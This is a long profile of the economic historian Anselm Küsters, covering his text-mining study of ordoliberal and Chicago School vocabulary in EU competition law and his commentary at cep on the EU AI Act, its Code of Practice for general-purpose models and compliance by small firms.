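# Anselm Küsters: economic historian and head of digital policy at the Centrum für Europäische Politik in Berlin

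## Training, research posts and the move to cep

Anselm Küsters is a German economic historian who works on European competition law, the regulation of digital technology and the use of software to study large collections of texts. Since 2022 he has headed the department for digitalisation and new technologies at the Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep), a think tank based in Freiburg. He works in its Berlin office and also holds research affiliations at the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory in Frankfurt and at Humboldt University in Berlin. In *Small is beautiful 2.0* (2026), a German-language book for general readers, he argued for a more decentralised digital economy.

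### Heidelberg, Oxford, Würzburg, Frankfurt

Küsters began studying history and German literature at Heidelberg in 2011 and added a second degree in economics there a year later. He finished the B.A. in 2015 and the B.Sc. in 2016, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's profile *Dr. Anselm Küsters*. He then studied for an M.Phil. in economic history at Oxford (2016–2018). In 2018 he began both a master's in European law at Würzburg (LL.M. Eur.), which he completed in 2020, and a doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt and the Max Planck Institute, which he completed in 2022.

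Küsters has a doctorate in medieval and modern history and a bachelor's degree in economics. His research has mostly dealt with what officials, judges and economists wrote about markets, and much less with prices or market shares.

Küsters's use of text mining, the method that runs through this research, goes back at least to his time at Oxford. Text mining is the use of software to count and compare words and phrases across many documents. At its simplest, a program counts how often certain terms occur in each report in a series, adjusts for the report's length and shows how the figure changes from year to year. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Digital Humanities*, scholars in this field can look at thousands or tens of thousands of texts, where a traditional reader would study one or two closely.

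For his M.Phil. thesis, Küsters used text mining to study how much ordoliberalism, the German school of economic thought that later became the subject of his doctorate, had shaped official advice. He analysed the annual reports that the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government, issued between 1964 and 2017. According to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's profile *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, he found that ordoliberal thought was not always present, contrary to the usual picture of a constant influence, and that particular ideas came back during domestic crises.

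In a related paper, Küsters examined the economic historian Barry Eichengreen's hypothesis that political and economic elites drew on lessons from the past when making decisions in the financial crisis and the eurozone crisis that followed. He analysed all 1,009 speeches that members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board gave between 2007 and 2015. He argued that some of the Board's economists showed a preference for stable prices and balanced budgets that came from specifically German memories of the interwar years. The *International Journal of Central Banking* published his work on the speeches in 2022, which by then covered 1997 to 2019.

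Counting speeches can show who used the analogy with the 1920s, but not whether it influenced a vote. A central banker who mentions the 1920s in a speech may have reached the decision for other reasons and chosen the history afterwards because it sounded good. Establishing whether the analogy influenced a vote requires minutes, letters or interviews.

Küsters has used the same tools on quite different material. In one article, he used a structural topic model to trace how the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit* wrote about southern Europe from 1946 to 2009. This statistical technique groups words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. In another, he and Florian Wittmann studied a century of sports stadium reviews in German architecture journals.

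### Ordoliberalism and the Chicago School

Küsters defended his doctoral thesis, *The Making and Unmaking of Ordoliberal Language*, at Goethe University in June 2022. In it, he studies European competition law from about 1950 to 2020. He argues that ordoliberal language dominated the field until the European Commission's reforms of the early 2000s, when concepts from the Chicago School and from newer economic research came to prevail.

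Ordoliberalism is the doctrine of the Freiburg School, which the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm founded at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. It holds that the state must set rules that keep markets competitive and limit private economic power, and should otherwise leave the outcome to the market. Eucken and Böhm saw cartels as a political problem as well as an economic one, because their members have enough power to restrict the freedom of others and put pressure on the government.

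The Chicago School, which took shape at the University of Chicago after the Second World War, judges business conduct mainly by its effect on efficiency and consumer welfare. It gives little weight to size and power by themselves. If a merger produces a very large company that makes its goods more cheaply and passes the saving on to consumers, a Chicago economist sees no reason to stop it.

Suppose a manufacturer that holds most of a market pays shops a rebate for stocking only its products. Someone trained in Freiburg would ask whether rivals can still reach customers, while someone trained in Chicago would ask whether customers pay more, or get less, than they would without the rebate. The two can easily reach opposite verdicts on the same contract. The contrast is simplified, since both schools had internal quarrels, but it explains why a historian might care which vocabulary officials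 and judges used.

The thesis won two awards in 2023, for rather different qualities. One was the Otto Hahn Medal from the Max Planck Society, the research organisation to which the Frankfurt institute belongs. Since 1978 the society has given the medal each year to up to 30 young researchers for outstanding achievements in their dissertations, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Anselm Küsters from Humboldt University of Berlin receives Otto Hahn Medal*, and Küsters received his, which comes with 7,500 euros, at a ceremony in Göttingen on 21 June. In *Otto Hahn Medal awarded to Anselm Küsters and Bruno Lima*, the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory credited him with capturing the influence of the economic schools on competition law "on an empirical basis for the first time". The claim that he was first deserves some caution because the institute was praising its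 own graduate.

The Roman Herzog Research Prize is more openly about policy. It rewards work on the social market economy, the post-war German model that combines competitive markets with social protection. The Roman Herzog Institut, a think tank founded in 2002 by former federal president Roman Herzog and Randolf Rodenstock, accepts dissertations and postdoctoral theses from any discipline. When the Roman Herzog Institut (2022) invited entries for the 2023 round, Rodenstock asked for work that engaged intensively with the social market economy and produced results people could use in practice. The prize suggests that the jury saw a use for Küsters's history of legal language in present-day debates, although such a history is not the most obvious source of practical results.

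### Several posts at once

Küsters moved into policy work in 2022 as head of department at cep. That year he also became an affiliated researcher at the Max Planck Institute and a postdoctoral researcher at Humboldt University, where he works with Torsten Hiltmann's chair of Digital History. At Humboldt he is preparing a habilitation, the second major piece of research by which German academics traditionally qualify for a professorship. Its subject is how public debate and regulation have responded to technological change.

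For the summer semester of 2025 he was also interim professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Stuttgart, temporarily taking over the duties of a chair. In March 2025 he published an article with Leo Goretti, Stella Morgana and Ananya Sharma in *The International Spectator* on the opportunities and difficulties of using generative AI for research.

In June 2026, cep's *Digitalisation & New Technologies* listed Küsters as head of the department. The Italian foreign-policy institute IAI gave him the same title on its author page, *Anselm Küsters*, in August 2026, but the June listing is better evidence because it comes from his employer and author pages tend to go stale. Küsters also described the job as current in the preface to his book, signed in November 2025.

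### What cep is

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep, or Centre for European Policy in English) is the think tank of a non-profit foundation, Stiftung Ordnungspolitik. It has no connection with the similarly named European Policy Centre or CEPS, both in Brussels. The authorities in Stuttgart recognised the foundation in June 2005, and the entry on cep in the directory On Think Tanks lists 2006 as the year cep began.

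cep is based in Freiburg, the home of Eucken and Böhm's school. It has an office in Berlin and partner institutes in Paris, founded in 2019, and Rome, founded in 2020. The network also has a Nordic hub in Helsinki, which works on digitalisation, AI and economic security and, according to cep's *About us* page, promotes ordoliberalism in Scandinavia and the Baltic states. cep is small for the subjects it covers. In October 2020 it reported 24 members of staff, with the experts divided equally between economists and lawyers (cep 2020). Küsters, as a historian, was a slightly unusual hire, though less so because he has degrees in both fields.

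Most of cep's work is assessing European Commission proposals before the EU adopts them. Its lawyers examine whether the EU has the power to act, whether the member states could do the job well enough themselves (subsidiarity) and whether the measure goes further than its purpose requires (proportionality). Its economists examine the measure's effect on markets. To give readers a quick summary, cep rates individual measures red, yellow or green.

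cep describes itself as independent of vested interests and neutral between parties. It does not claim to be neutral between economic doctrines. An earlier self-description by cep named its standard as "modern, liberal, market-based ordoeconomics", and the foundation set out what this means in Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, its annual report. The foundation traces its economics to two Freiburg professors, Eucken and Friedrich August von Hayek. The state sets the rules and individuals act freely within them. Direct intervention in the market is justifiable only where the market fails to reach an efficient result, and only if the intervention then raises efficiency.

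That last condition is a little surprising. Eucken and Böhm objected to private power as such, and a test of efficiency alone is arguably closer to the Chicago school than to the Freiburg school. Hayek's influence may partly explain it, since he came to Freiburg only in 1962, twelve years after Eucken's death, and expected less from state action against powerful companies. But cep does not seem to apply the condition very strictly. The same annual report describes a joint study by several departments that proposed new levies on American digital companies and treated breaking their monopoly power as a precondition for taxing them effectively. So cep's doctrine leaves Küsters a fair amount of room, and the word "market-based" is not a reliable guide to his position on a given law.

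In its entry of 27 May 2026 in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the foundation reported donations of between 1.46 and 1.47 million euros for 2025. Donations were its largest source of income, followed by commercial activity, and it received no public grant above 10,000 euros. It reported spending no more than 10,000 euros on lobbying that year. The only bill on which it declared a position concerned offshore wind and power lines, not digital policy.

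The entry lists no donors. In *Your support for our work*, a public appeal, cep argues that donations "small and large" keep it independent of individuals and interest groups. This is plausible if the money comes from many people and less so if it comes from a few companies. The total alone doesn't show which is true. This is somewhat relevant to Küsters because his department deals with laws that can cost or save technology companies a lot of money. Nothing in the register points to a conflict of interest.

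cep sorts its publications into series. The cepPolicyBrief assesses a particular EU proposal or strategy, sometimes in a short and a long version. The cepStudy, the cepInput and the cepAdhoc each take up a particular aspect of a policy or a planned law, and there are also dossiers and commissioned opinions. Authors may use language models to search literature, check code or polish their prose. Under its AI policy, cep has them disclose it in the methodology when a model helped to classify data, and responsibility for the conclusions stays with the human author.

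By April 2024 cep listed fourteen of these papers on Küsters's staff page: eight cepInputs, four cepStudies, one cepPolicyBrief and one cepAdhoc. They had appeared at a rate of close to one a month, whereas his thesis took four years. Their subjects included space policy, raw materials, the metaverse and populism on social media. The earliest, a cepAdhoc of 9 December 2022 on AI as a systemic risk, came out nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

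## How he measured ideas in European competition law

The EU's founding Treaties restrict cartels and the abuse of dominant positions, but they don't clearly define competition or rank the goals it should serve. Lawyers and historians have long disagreed about whose ideas filled the gap. Küsters gave his answer in his doctoral thesis, *The Making and Unmaking of Ordoliberal Language*, published in 2023 as a 796-page book. He treats the ordoliberals as a "linguistic community", a group with its own vocabulary. If they had such a vocabulary, a historian can look for their influence by searching for their words in documents that other people wrote.

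In Küsters's account, the delegations negotiating the Treaty in the 1950s had different ideas of what competition was and often misunderstood one another. The ordoliberals had their chance later, when officials and judges had to apply the vague new rules to real companies. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars and advisers close to the Freiburg School supplied concepts that the Commission and the courts took up. The Commission's reforms of the early 2000s, known as the More Economic Approach, ended that period by giving more weight to economic analysis of effects. The new vocabulary came from the Chicago School and from industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms with market power behave.

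In one of the best-known rival accounts, the American legal scholar David Gerber argued in 1998 that ordoliberal ideas had strongly shaped European competition law from early on, and Küsters partly agrees. In another, Hubert Buch-Hansen and Angela Wigger (2011) thought ordoliberalism mattered less once officials applied the rules, and pointed instead to national mercantilism and neoliberal ideas. Küsters also disagrees with Pinar Akman and Hussein Kassim, who wrote a 2010 article on "myths" in EU competition policy, over how early efficiency became important.

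### Eleven thousand documents

The book draws on archives, interviews with participants and a close reading of cases. *Semantic Shifts in EU Competition Law* (Küsters, 2024), an article in the journal *EconPol Forum*, summarises the book's main quantitative chapter. Küsters used EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, to collect 8,635 Commission acts and 2,391 court judgments from 1961 to 2021 on cartels, dominant firms, mergers and state aid. Software split the English texts into words, removed very common ones such as "the", and labelled each document with its year and institution.

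Legal scholars usually pick out important cases or classify cases by hand. Küsters argues that text mining avoids the subjectivity of both methods. It does so for the choice of documents, but much less for the choice of words, because he still chose those himself. The collection also includes corrections, amendments and consolidated versions, so he presumably counted some passages more than once.

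He first worked out which words should be common if each rival account were right. "Freedom" and "power" predominated until 1980, which fits Gerber's account. "Efficiency" hardly appeared, especially in the 1960s, which counts against Akman and Kassim's. "Competitiveness" and "privatisation" were also uncommon, contrary to what one would expect from Buch-Hansen and Wigger's. In the 1970s and 1980s the Commission, but not the Court of Justice, wrote more about "industrial" and "social" matters.

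Although the word "integration" was rare, "exports" was frequent, and Küsters took this as a sign that officials cared about joining up national markets. But mercantilists also talk about exports. Küsters concedes that the word appears in different contexts, and the count alone can't distinguish between them.

Word pairs are somewhat better, because an adjective narrows down what the writer meant by "competition". Küsters counted a dozen, including "free", "fair", "undistorted", "workable" and "perfect" competition. "Effective competition" was by far the most frequent, which surprised him because legal scholars usually stress "free" and "undistorted" competition. Pairs that he associates with American thinking, such as "workable competition" and "efficient competition", were rare. He found similar trends in the *Common Market Law Review*, a leading journal, although its authors write about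 these same decisions and could hardly avoid repeating their phrases.

### Dictionaries, tone and the date of the shift

In this kind of research, a dictionary is a long list of terms typical of one school. Küsters compiled an ordoliberal list by hand from the school's main works. For the Chicago school, he added "post-Chicago" terms to a list that other researchers had built to study American judges. The program then calculates what share of each year's text comes from each list.

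In an invented example, a decision has 2,000 words left after cleaning. It contains "power" twelve times, "choice" five times and "order" three times, so its ordoliberal share is 20 out of 2,000, or 1 per cent. It also contains "consumer" six times, "welfare" three times and "productivity" once, which gives a Chicago share of 0.5 per cent. If the Commission added 2,000 words of statistics that used neither vocabulary, both shares would fall by half even if its views had not changed.

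Because hand-made lists invite the suspicion that the author chose words that suited him, Küsters also had an algorithm build a pair of lists. It extracted the 2,000 most distinctive word pairs from *ORDO*, the ordoliberals' journal, and another 2,000 from the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Chicago's. It measured distinctiveness by tf-idf, a score that is high when a term is frequent in one body of text and rare elsewhere. In its common form:

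tf-idf = (term's share of the text) × log(number of collections ÷ number of collections containing the term)

Suppose there are ten collections (these numbers are also invented). "Economic policy" makes up 3 in every 1,000 word pairs in *ORDO* but appears in all ten collections, so its score is 0.003 × log(10/10), or zero. "Economic constitution" makes up only 1 in every 1,000 but appears in two collections, so its score is 0.001 × log(10/2), or about 0.0016 with natural logarithms, and it ranks above the more common phrase. The automatic lists generally confirmed the trends from the hand-made ones, particularly for the ordoliberal vocabulary.

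Küsters found that ordoliberal terms predominated early on in the Court's judgments, and that over the past twenty years the Commission used fewer ordoliberal terms and more Chicago terms. This shift came later than in the usual account, which places the neoliberal turn in the 1980s or early 1990s. The language changed more markedly under Mario Monti, competition commissioner from 1999 to 2004, than under Peter Sutherland, who held the post from 1985 to 1988 and whose term contributed little to the change. The commissioners' speeches also changed late.

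This is probably his most useful result. It compares each list with itself over time, so it doesn't depend on the lists being equally good, and several of his other measures also point to the years around 2000. The measures differ more on when the ordoliberal period was at its height. Measured by single words, it was over by about 1980, but measured by the phrase "effective competition", it ran from the 1970s to the early 2000s.

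Küsters also measured tone. He expected early ordoliberals and their followers to write about restraints of competition with some indignation, and economists weighing costs and benefits to write more coolly. He took the passages within ten words of "competition", about 43,600 from the Commission and 42,500 from the courts, and scored them with a list of 11,709 positive and negative words. The scoring also adjusts for negation and emphasis, so that "not harmful" doesn't count as "harmful". The Commission's tone became more positive from the early 2000s, while the courts' tone stayed negative in almost every year.

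He also fitted a structural topic model with 60 topics. Cartels and distribution systems took up much of the early case law. Abuse of dominance and state aid grew between the 1980s and the 2000s, and patents, public services and mergers came later. Küsters reads the growth of topics about product quality and transactions as a further sign of the Chicago School's emphasis on efficiency. He also warns that such topics must be interpreted cautiously, because words can cluster statistically without forming a coherent idea, and researchers may find in them what they hoped to find.

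### From words to influence

In the dictionary results, the ordoliberal and Chicago curves look strikingly alike. Küsters suggests that this may reflect the schools' common roots in neoliberalism and their heavy use of economic terms. Another explanation is that both lists partly measure how much economics a document contains. His additions to the Chicago list make this more likely. His book has a section on "post-Chicago criticism", the work of economists who used game theory and industrial organisation to challenge Chicago's conclusions. A Commission official who borrowed their terms to argue for blocking a merger would raise the "neoliberal" curve.

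The ordoliberal word count also has a problem, with the word "power". Küsters admits that such words are almost obligatory in certain cases. The Commission can't find that a firm abused a dominant position without discussing its power, whether or not its officials hold ordoliberal views. "Order", which also contributes heavily to the ordoliberal count, appears in "in order to" and in references to court orders, which a plain count would include. So the finding that ordoliberal vocabulary had the larger share overall means rather little.

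The mix of cases changed, which is a more serious problem, at least for the dating. Mergers became more prominent and decisions on agreements between companies declined. Küsters notes that the decline may be due to legal changes such as the end of the notification system, under which companies submitted their agreements to the Commission for clearance until 2004, the last year of Monti's term. A merger decision uses different words from a cartel decision even if the same person writes both. The evidence for a change in tone has a similar weakness, since the positive passages typically come from decisions that found no infringement. Comparing abuse decisions only with other abuse decisions, decade by decade, would be a fairer test of whether officials changed how they thought.

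Even so, there is good reason to think the shift was real. The Commission adopted reforms meant to bring in more economics, and it would be odd if its language had stayed the same. But the change in the counts doesn't show how much the ideas changed.

Stones (2024), in *Antitrust Schools of Thought*, warned that comparing groups from different historical periods can exaggerate their disagreements. Some of the difference between a Freiburg text of the 1940s and a Chicago text of the 1970s comes from thirty years of developments in economics.

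Küsters's study of speeches at the European Central Bank (ECB) shows that counting keywords can overstate how often speakers drew lessons from history. In *Applying Lessons from the Past*, Küsters (2022) found that historical analogies became more common at the height of the financial crisis, from 2009 to 2011. *Is the ECB applying lessons from the past* describes how he searched the 1,009 speeches of 2007–2015 for "hyperinflation", "1923", "1929", "1930" and "1930s", and got hits in 90. He read all 90 and found that in almost half, the speaker had only made a loose comparison, along the lines of "the deepest crisis since 1929", and drew no lesson from it. Speakers did draw a lesson in the rest, about 5 per cent of all the speeches. They usually cited 1923 to argue for stable prices, and they cited 1929 to warn of too little liquidity.

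If nearly half the hits for a term as specific as "1923" had to be discarded, the proportion could be much higher for "power" or "choice". Nobody can read every such hit in 11,000 legal documents, but a random sample of a few hundred would give a rough estimate.

His earlier work on the German Council of Economic Experts addressed a broader claim, made after the euro crisis by commentators such as the *Financial Times* columnist Wolfgang Münchau, that German economics was thoroughly ordoliberal. *In Search of Ordoliberalism* (Küsters 2019) applied topic modelling to the Council's annual reports, 21,936 pages in all. It divided them into a Keynesian period up to 1974, a supply-side period up to 1989, a post-unification period up to 2007 and the euro crisis. As in the book on competition law, Küsters described a series of periods rather than a fixed national or European character. Topic models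 suit this modest claim because it requires only that the subject matter changed.

### A German word in English translation

In the competition study, Küsters also faced a difficulty that the German reports didn't pose, because he searched English texts for terms the ordoliberals had coined in German. The phrases that should identify an ordoliberal, "complete competition" and "performance competition", do not occur in his collection.

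Küsters attributes this to translation. After reading the passages, he considers "effective competition" a plausible translation of *vollständiger Wettbewerb* (literally "complete competition"), Eucken's ideal. This matters to his argument because "effective competition" is the most common word pair in the collection, and its long popularity is one of his main reasons for calling the years from the 1970s to the early 2000s strongly ordoliberal.

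The lawyer Peter Behrens accepts that ordoliberalism had influence, but he gives a reason to doubt the translation. *The ordoliberal concept of "abuse" of a dominant position* argues that Gerber and Akman both got the origins wrong because they identified ordoliberalism with Eucken's early version. By the time the Treaty was being negotiated, the next generation had dropped complete competition as a standard and accepted that a firm might become dominant by being good at its business. Hans von der Groeben, the first competition commissioner, who had strong ties to ordoliberalism, expressly distanced himself from "perfect competition" in a speech to a parliamentary committee in 1961. He wanted to protect as much competition as conditions in each market allowed.

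That sounds a lot like "effective competition" in the ordinary English sense. If Behrens is right, the phrase may well be ordoliberal in a 1970s decision, but it would express the later doctrine rather than translate Eucken. Readers can tell only from the surrounding argument whether it is ordoliberal, because many people who had never heard of the Freiburg School also favoured effective competition.

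*Leistungswettbewerb*, or competition by performance, is the harder case, and a better one for Küsters. It means that a firm wins customers with a better or cheaper product, not by obstructing its rivals. Böhm and his fellow jurist Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker considered conduct fair only if it left others' freedom intact. They also wanted the law to distinguish fair from unfair conduct in advance. Küsters explains that the experience of the 1930s and 1940s made them fear that an authority which studied the effects of each practice separately would become too lenient and give lobbyists too much room.

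EU translators often rendered *Leistungswettbewerb* as "normal competition" or "competition on the merits". In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, a 1979 case about a Swiss drug company's exclusive contracts and loyalty rebates, the Court of Justice defined abuse roughly as a dominant firm using methods different from those of "normal competition" and thereby hindering the competition left in the market. A German competition lawyer is likely to recognise *Leistungswettbewerb* in that phrase, which to a program is just a pair of everyday words. Weck, commenting in German on draft EU guidelines on abuse, still discusses the first step of the test as a departure from *Leistungswettbewerb* and cites *Hoffmann-La Roche*.

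The counts can help identify a concept in the judgments, but they don't show where the judges got it. Behrens traces one such idea to the Commission through Mestmäcker. In the early 1970s it was unsettled whether the ban on abuse covered only the exploitation of customers, for instance through excessive prices, or also the exclusion of rivals. René Joliet, later a judge at the Court, argued that it covered only exploitation. Mestmäcker argued that it must also protect the competition remaining in a market, so that customers keep a choice. He was then a special adviser to the Commission and prepared its decision in *Continental Can*, the first case on the point. In 1973 the Court accepted his reading, holding that the ban also covers practices that hurt consumers "through their impact on an effective competition structure".

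So in this case "effective competition" is part of an ordoliberal argument, and we know who made it. A single case like this is better evidence of influence than a rising word count, which is mainly useful for showing whether the language then spread. The book's archival work and interviews therefore matter more to its thesis than the word counts that made it distinctive.

### How abrupt was the change?

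Competition lawyers were slow to review the book. The thesis won its two awards in the year the book came out, but Viktorija Morozovaite's five-page review appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Comparative Legal History*, as announced in *Book Review* (Morozovaite, 2026). Morozovaite connects the book with the revived debate over what competition law is for in an age of powerful technology companies, and she still describes the law's origins as contested. Oliński's three-page review, *Anselm Küsters, The Making and Unmaking of Ordoliberal Language* (2026), appeared in the *Yearbook of Antitrust and Regulatory Studies* in Warsaw.

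Küsters has since summarized his findings more boldly than he first reported them. In *From market failure to a question of democracy* (2026), an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, he compared traditional reading to a walk in the woods and text mining to a satellite image. He said that ordoliberal terms appeared throughout European law until the 2000s, when a pure logic of efficiency replaced them "almost abruptly".

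This claim is broader than his own evidence supports. In the 2024 article Küsters found that the Commission had only partly adopted the new vocabulary and that the courts had largely kept the old one. In the interview he listed competition on the merits among the replaced terms, but two years earlier he had described it as back at the centre of the debate, citing the Court's judgment on football's Super League and the *Google Shopping* case. Behrens likewise found that the More Economic Approach had not swayed the courts. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice still asked whether a dominant firm's conduct restricted the buyer's freedom to choose a supplier.

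The article is the better guide, but the courts may have kept the old vocabulary partly because of the nature of their work. Judges repeat the formulas of earlier judgments and, as Küsters points out, check the Commission's complex economic assessments only for manifest errors, so they have less occasion to use economic terms of their own. In the last chapter of his book, Küsters asks whether European competition law is going through a "re-ordoliberalisation". If the courts never really abandoned ordoliberal thinking, that question is mostly about the Commission.

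## His positions on governing AI in the EU

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, must check their training data, provide for human oversight and test for accuracy. Chatbot providers mostly just have to ensure that users are told they are dealing with a machine, and providers of most other software have no new duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, have their own rules, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

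The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans and a duty to ensure staff understand the AI they use took effect on 2 February 2025, according to WPK's *Guide for SMEs on the AI Regulation*. The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, and the high-risk rules were due a year later. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It would delay most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. By July 2026 the newsletter Boost AI's *AI Rules Are Changing* (2026) was telling small firms they had more time to prepare.

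Küsters has been writing about this law since before the EU adopted it. He usually wants less paperwork for small firms and rules that can adapt as the technology changes, but he has also criticised drafts for being too lenient on large firms.

### Models that learn from calm times

In *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis* (2022), Küsters warned that AI systems learn from past data, most of it from fairly normal times, and become unreliable when conditions change. His best example is the fraud-detection software of the American company FICO, which large banks rely on. At the start of the pandemic, the software was still based on people doing most of their shopping in person, so when lockdowns moved shopping online, it flagged large numbers of purchases as suspicious and recommended refusing millions of legitimate ones. Credit scores in China had similar problems because they drew on people's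 hobbies and shopping habits, which had also changed suddenly.

He proposed that the Act classify systems according to circumstances. During a war, a pandemic or a failure of critical infrastructure, systems that normally had only light transparency duties would have to meet the high-risk standards. He also wanted companies to disclose the main findings of their AI audits so that other experts could check them.

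The diagnosis has held up well. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025), which oversees the EU's financial system, likewise warned that AI relies on past data and so handles rare, extreme events poorly. The remedy is less convincing, because a company can't collect better training data in the week a war breaks out, and somebody would have to decide when a crisis had begun and ended. The Act as adopted has no such crisis mechanism, although the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list.

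Küsters also cited a McKinsey survey suggesting that most firms did not regularly monitor their AI programs after launch. Requiring them to do so seems the better half of his proposal, because it would have caught the FICO problem without anyone declaring an emergency.

### Reorganising the Commission

Before the 2024 European elections, Küsters turned from the law to the institutions that would have to apply it. In *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It* (2024), he described three obstacles. First, Europe lacked expertise and resources. It had produced 21 notable AI models in 2023, compared with 61 from the United States. Second, a few foreign companies dominated the market. Third, experts negotiated the rules among themselves, while citizens' panels risked becoming "a farce" if their members had no real influence.

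He recommended that the Commission use AI for its own routine tasks and forecasting, and that EU procurement law require open-source software. He wanted to make it easier for consumer groups to take part in competition cases against large platforms, and to give individuals more scope to enforce digital rules in court. He attributed some of the EU's incoherence to rivalry between the competition and industry directorates, and wanted a mandate that cut across departments. He also wanted public bodies that use algorithms to help make decisions to disclose how the systems work.

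His most distinctive proposal was the "policy product trial", in which regulators and companies would try out a rule together for a short, fixed period, measure its costs and benefits, and correct it, much as programmers test and revise software. He argued that legislators could not predict AI well enough to write detailed rules that would last.

The whole programme rested on the idea that EU governance must become like digital technology: efficient, networked, cooperative, transparent, decentralised and iterative. This is a weak argument, because a regulator doesn't need to resemble what it regulates, as bank supervisors show. Küsters also complained in the same paper that today's digital technologies favour centralised power and that the companies behind them are opaque, so his list describes the technology he would like to see more than the technology Brussels has to regulate. Some of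 the aims also conflict, since consulting more people usually slows legislation down, and a small company may have to adapt to a trial rule one year and abandon it the next.

The point about resources is much stronger. The new AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, was to start with 46.5 million euros, less than half what Britain planned to spend on its AI officials. It offered salaries far below those in industry. The EU had initially assigned only about 80 people to enforce the Digital Markets Act. Küsters acknowledged that policy trials would need staff and money that the EU did not seem to have.

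The AI Office was more modest than Küsters had hoped. The Commission created it by restructuring an existing department, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported. But policy on the use of AI soon moved closer to his position. In October 2025 the Commission adopted its Apply AI strategy, which encourages companies and public bodies to use the technology. By January 2026 critics were making the opposite complaint to his, accusing the Commission in Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) of sacrificing its digital rules to AI hype.

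### Three drafts of a code

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can comply. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with nearly 1,000 participants, and cep joined the working group on identifying and assessing systemic risks.

The first draft of the Code appeared in mid-November 2024, and two weeks later Küsters commented on it in *Towards Robust AI Governance in Europe* (2024), which cep also published in French as *Vers une gouvernance robuste de l'IA en Europe* (2024). He welcomed the draft's principles but found them too vague to help small companies. He suggested standard compliance templates, subsidised access to outside testing, exemptions from some reporting duties, and automatic expiry for some rules unless they were renewed. He also wanted the Code to protect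 freedom of expression explicitly, because people increasingly get their information through AI models. To counter disinformation, he recommended that developers prefer counter-arguments and advance warnings to outright censorship.

He asked the drafters to include the risk of cascading effects, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others. He said developers should keep assessing a model after its release and collect data on how people use it, while protecting users' privacy. He also suggested checking whether different assessors rate the same risk the same way, a routine test in the social sciences that would show how much a rating depends on the assessor.

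Küsters did not fully resolve whether the EU should exempt small developers from some rules or apply the same rules to everyone and help small developers comply. He thought exemptions might be better for competitiveness, but conceded that a strict view of safety favours uniform rules, since a small company's model could also pose a systemic risk. Uniform rules seem right for the most capable models, because the damage a model can do doesn't depend on the size of its developer.

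Küsters called the next draft a "significant improvement" in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk* (2025), though he still found ambiguous language and unclear rules on when a developer may release a model. He was more critical in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (March 2025), warning that the Code could fail and that it mostly wrote down what large American companies already did. The drafters had severely restricted external audits, removed explicit protection for whistleblowers and replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones. He also wanted a clear threshold at which a company that adapts someone else's model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider.

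From the technology industry, by contrast, the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that "regulatory overreach" in the same draft would put companies that signed at a disadvantage.

Küsters defended external audits partly on competition grounds, arguing that dominant companies can carry out internal audits more easily. This is only half persuasive, since rich companies can also hire outside auditors more easily. The better reason for external audits is that a developer has an interest in its own model passing.

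The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and several of its provisions match what Küsters had asked for. Developers of models with systemic risk must normally bring in independent evaluators and must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code also encourages internal reporting channels, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and it lists a tendency to cascade as a feature of systemic risk. Separate Commission guidelines set the threshold for adapted models. As a rule of thumb, a company that adapts a model becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

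None of this shows that he changed the text. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft alone, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Many other people wanted outside audits too. His earlier worry about staffing still applies. Prović (2025) concluded in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

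### Small firms: prepare or wait?

In October 2025, Küsters advised companies on preparing for the Act's high-risk rules, then due to apply from August 2026. *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe's New Ambitious AI Regulation* (Küsters, 2025) argues that the Act is a burden, but one that well-prepared companies can turn to their advantage. Examining training data for bias, as the Act requires, should make a firm's products more accurate and improve its reputation. Small firms could share the work with others and apply for EU funding. A week earlier, Küsters and Waber (2025) had made a similar case in the *Harvard Business Review*, in *How SMEs Can Prepare for the EU's AI Regulations*.

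The argument is strongest where customers care about compliance and can check it. A hospital buying diagnostic software may well pay more for documented data, but someone choosing a cheap scheduling tool probably won't. Understanding the law also costs about as much for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand.

cep's announcement mentioned fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, which makes the threat to small firms sound worse than it is. For them the Act applies whichever amount is lower. A company with a turnover of 10 million euros would risk at most 300,000 euros for such a violation, which is still painful.

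Toffaletti drew the opposite conclusion from the same deadline. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, he argued for a postponement because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities that firms needed were not ready. He had a point. After its government collapsed, Germany, for example, missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, as Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explained. A company can examine its data without an official standard, but it can't know whether its documentation will satisfy an authority that doesn't exist yet.

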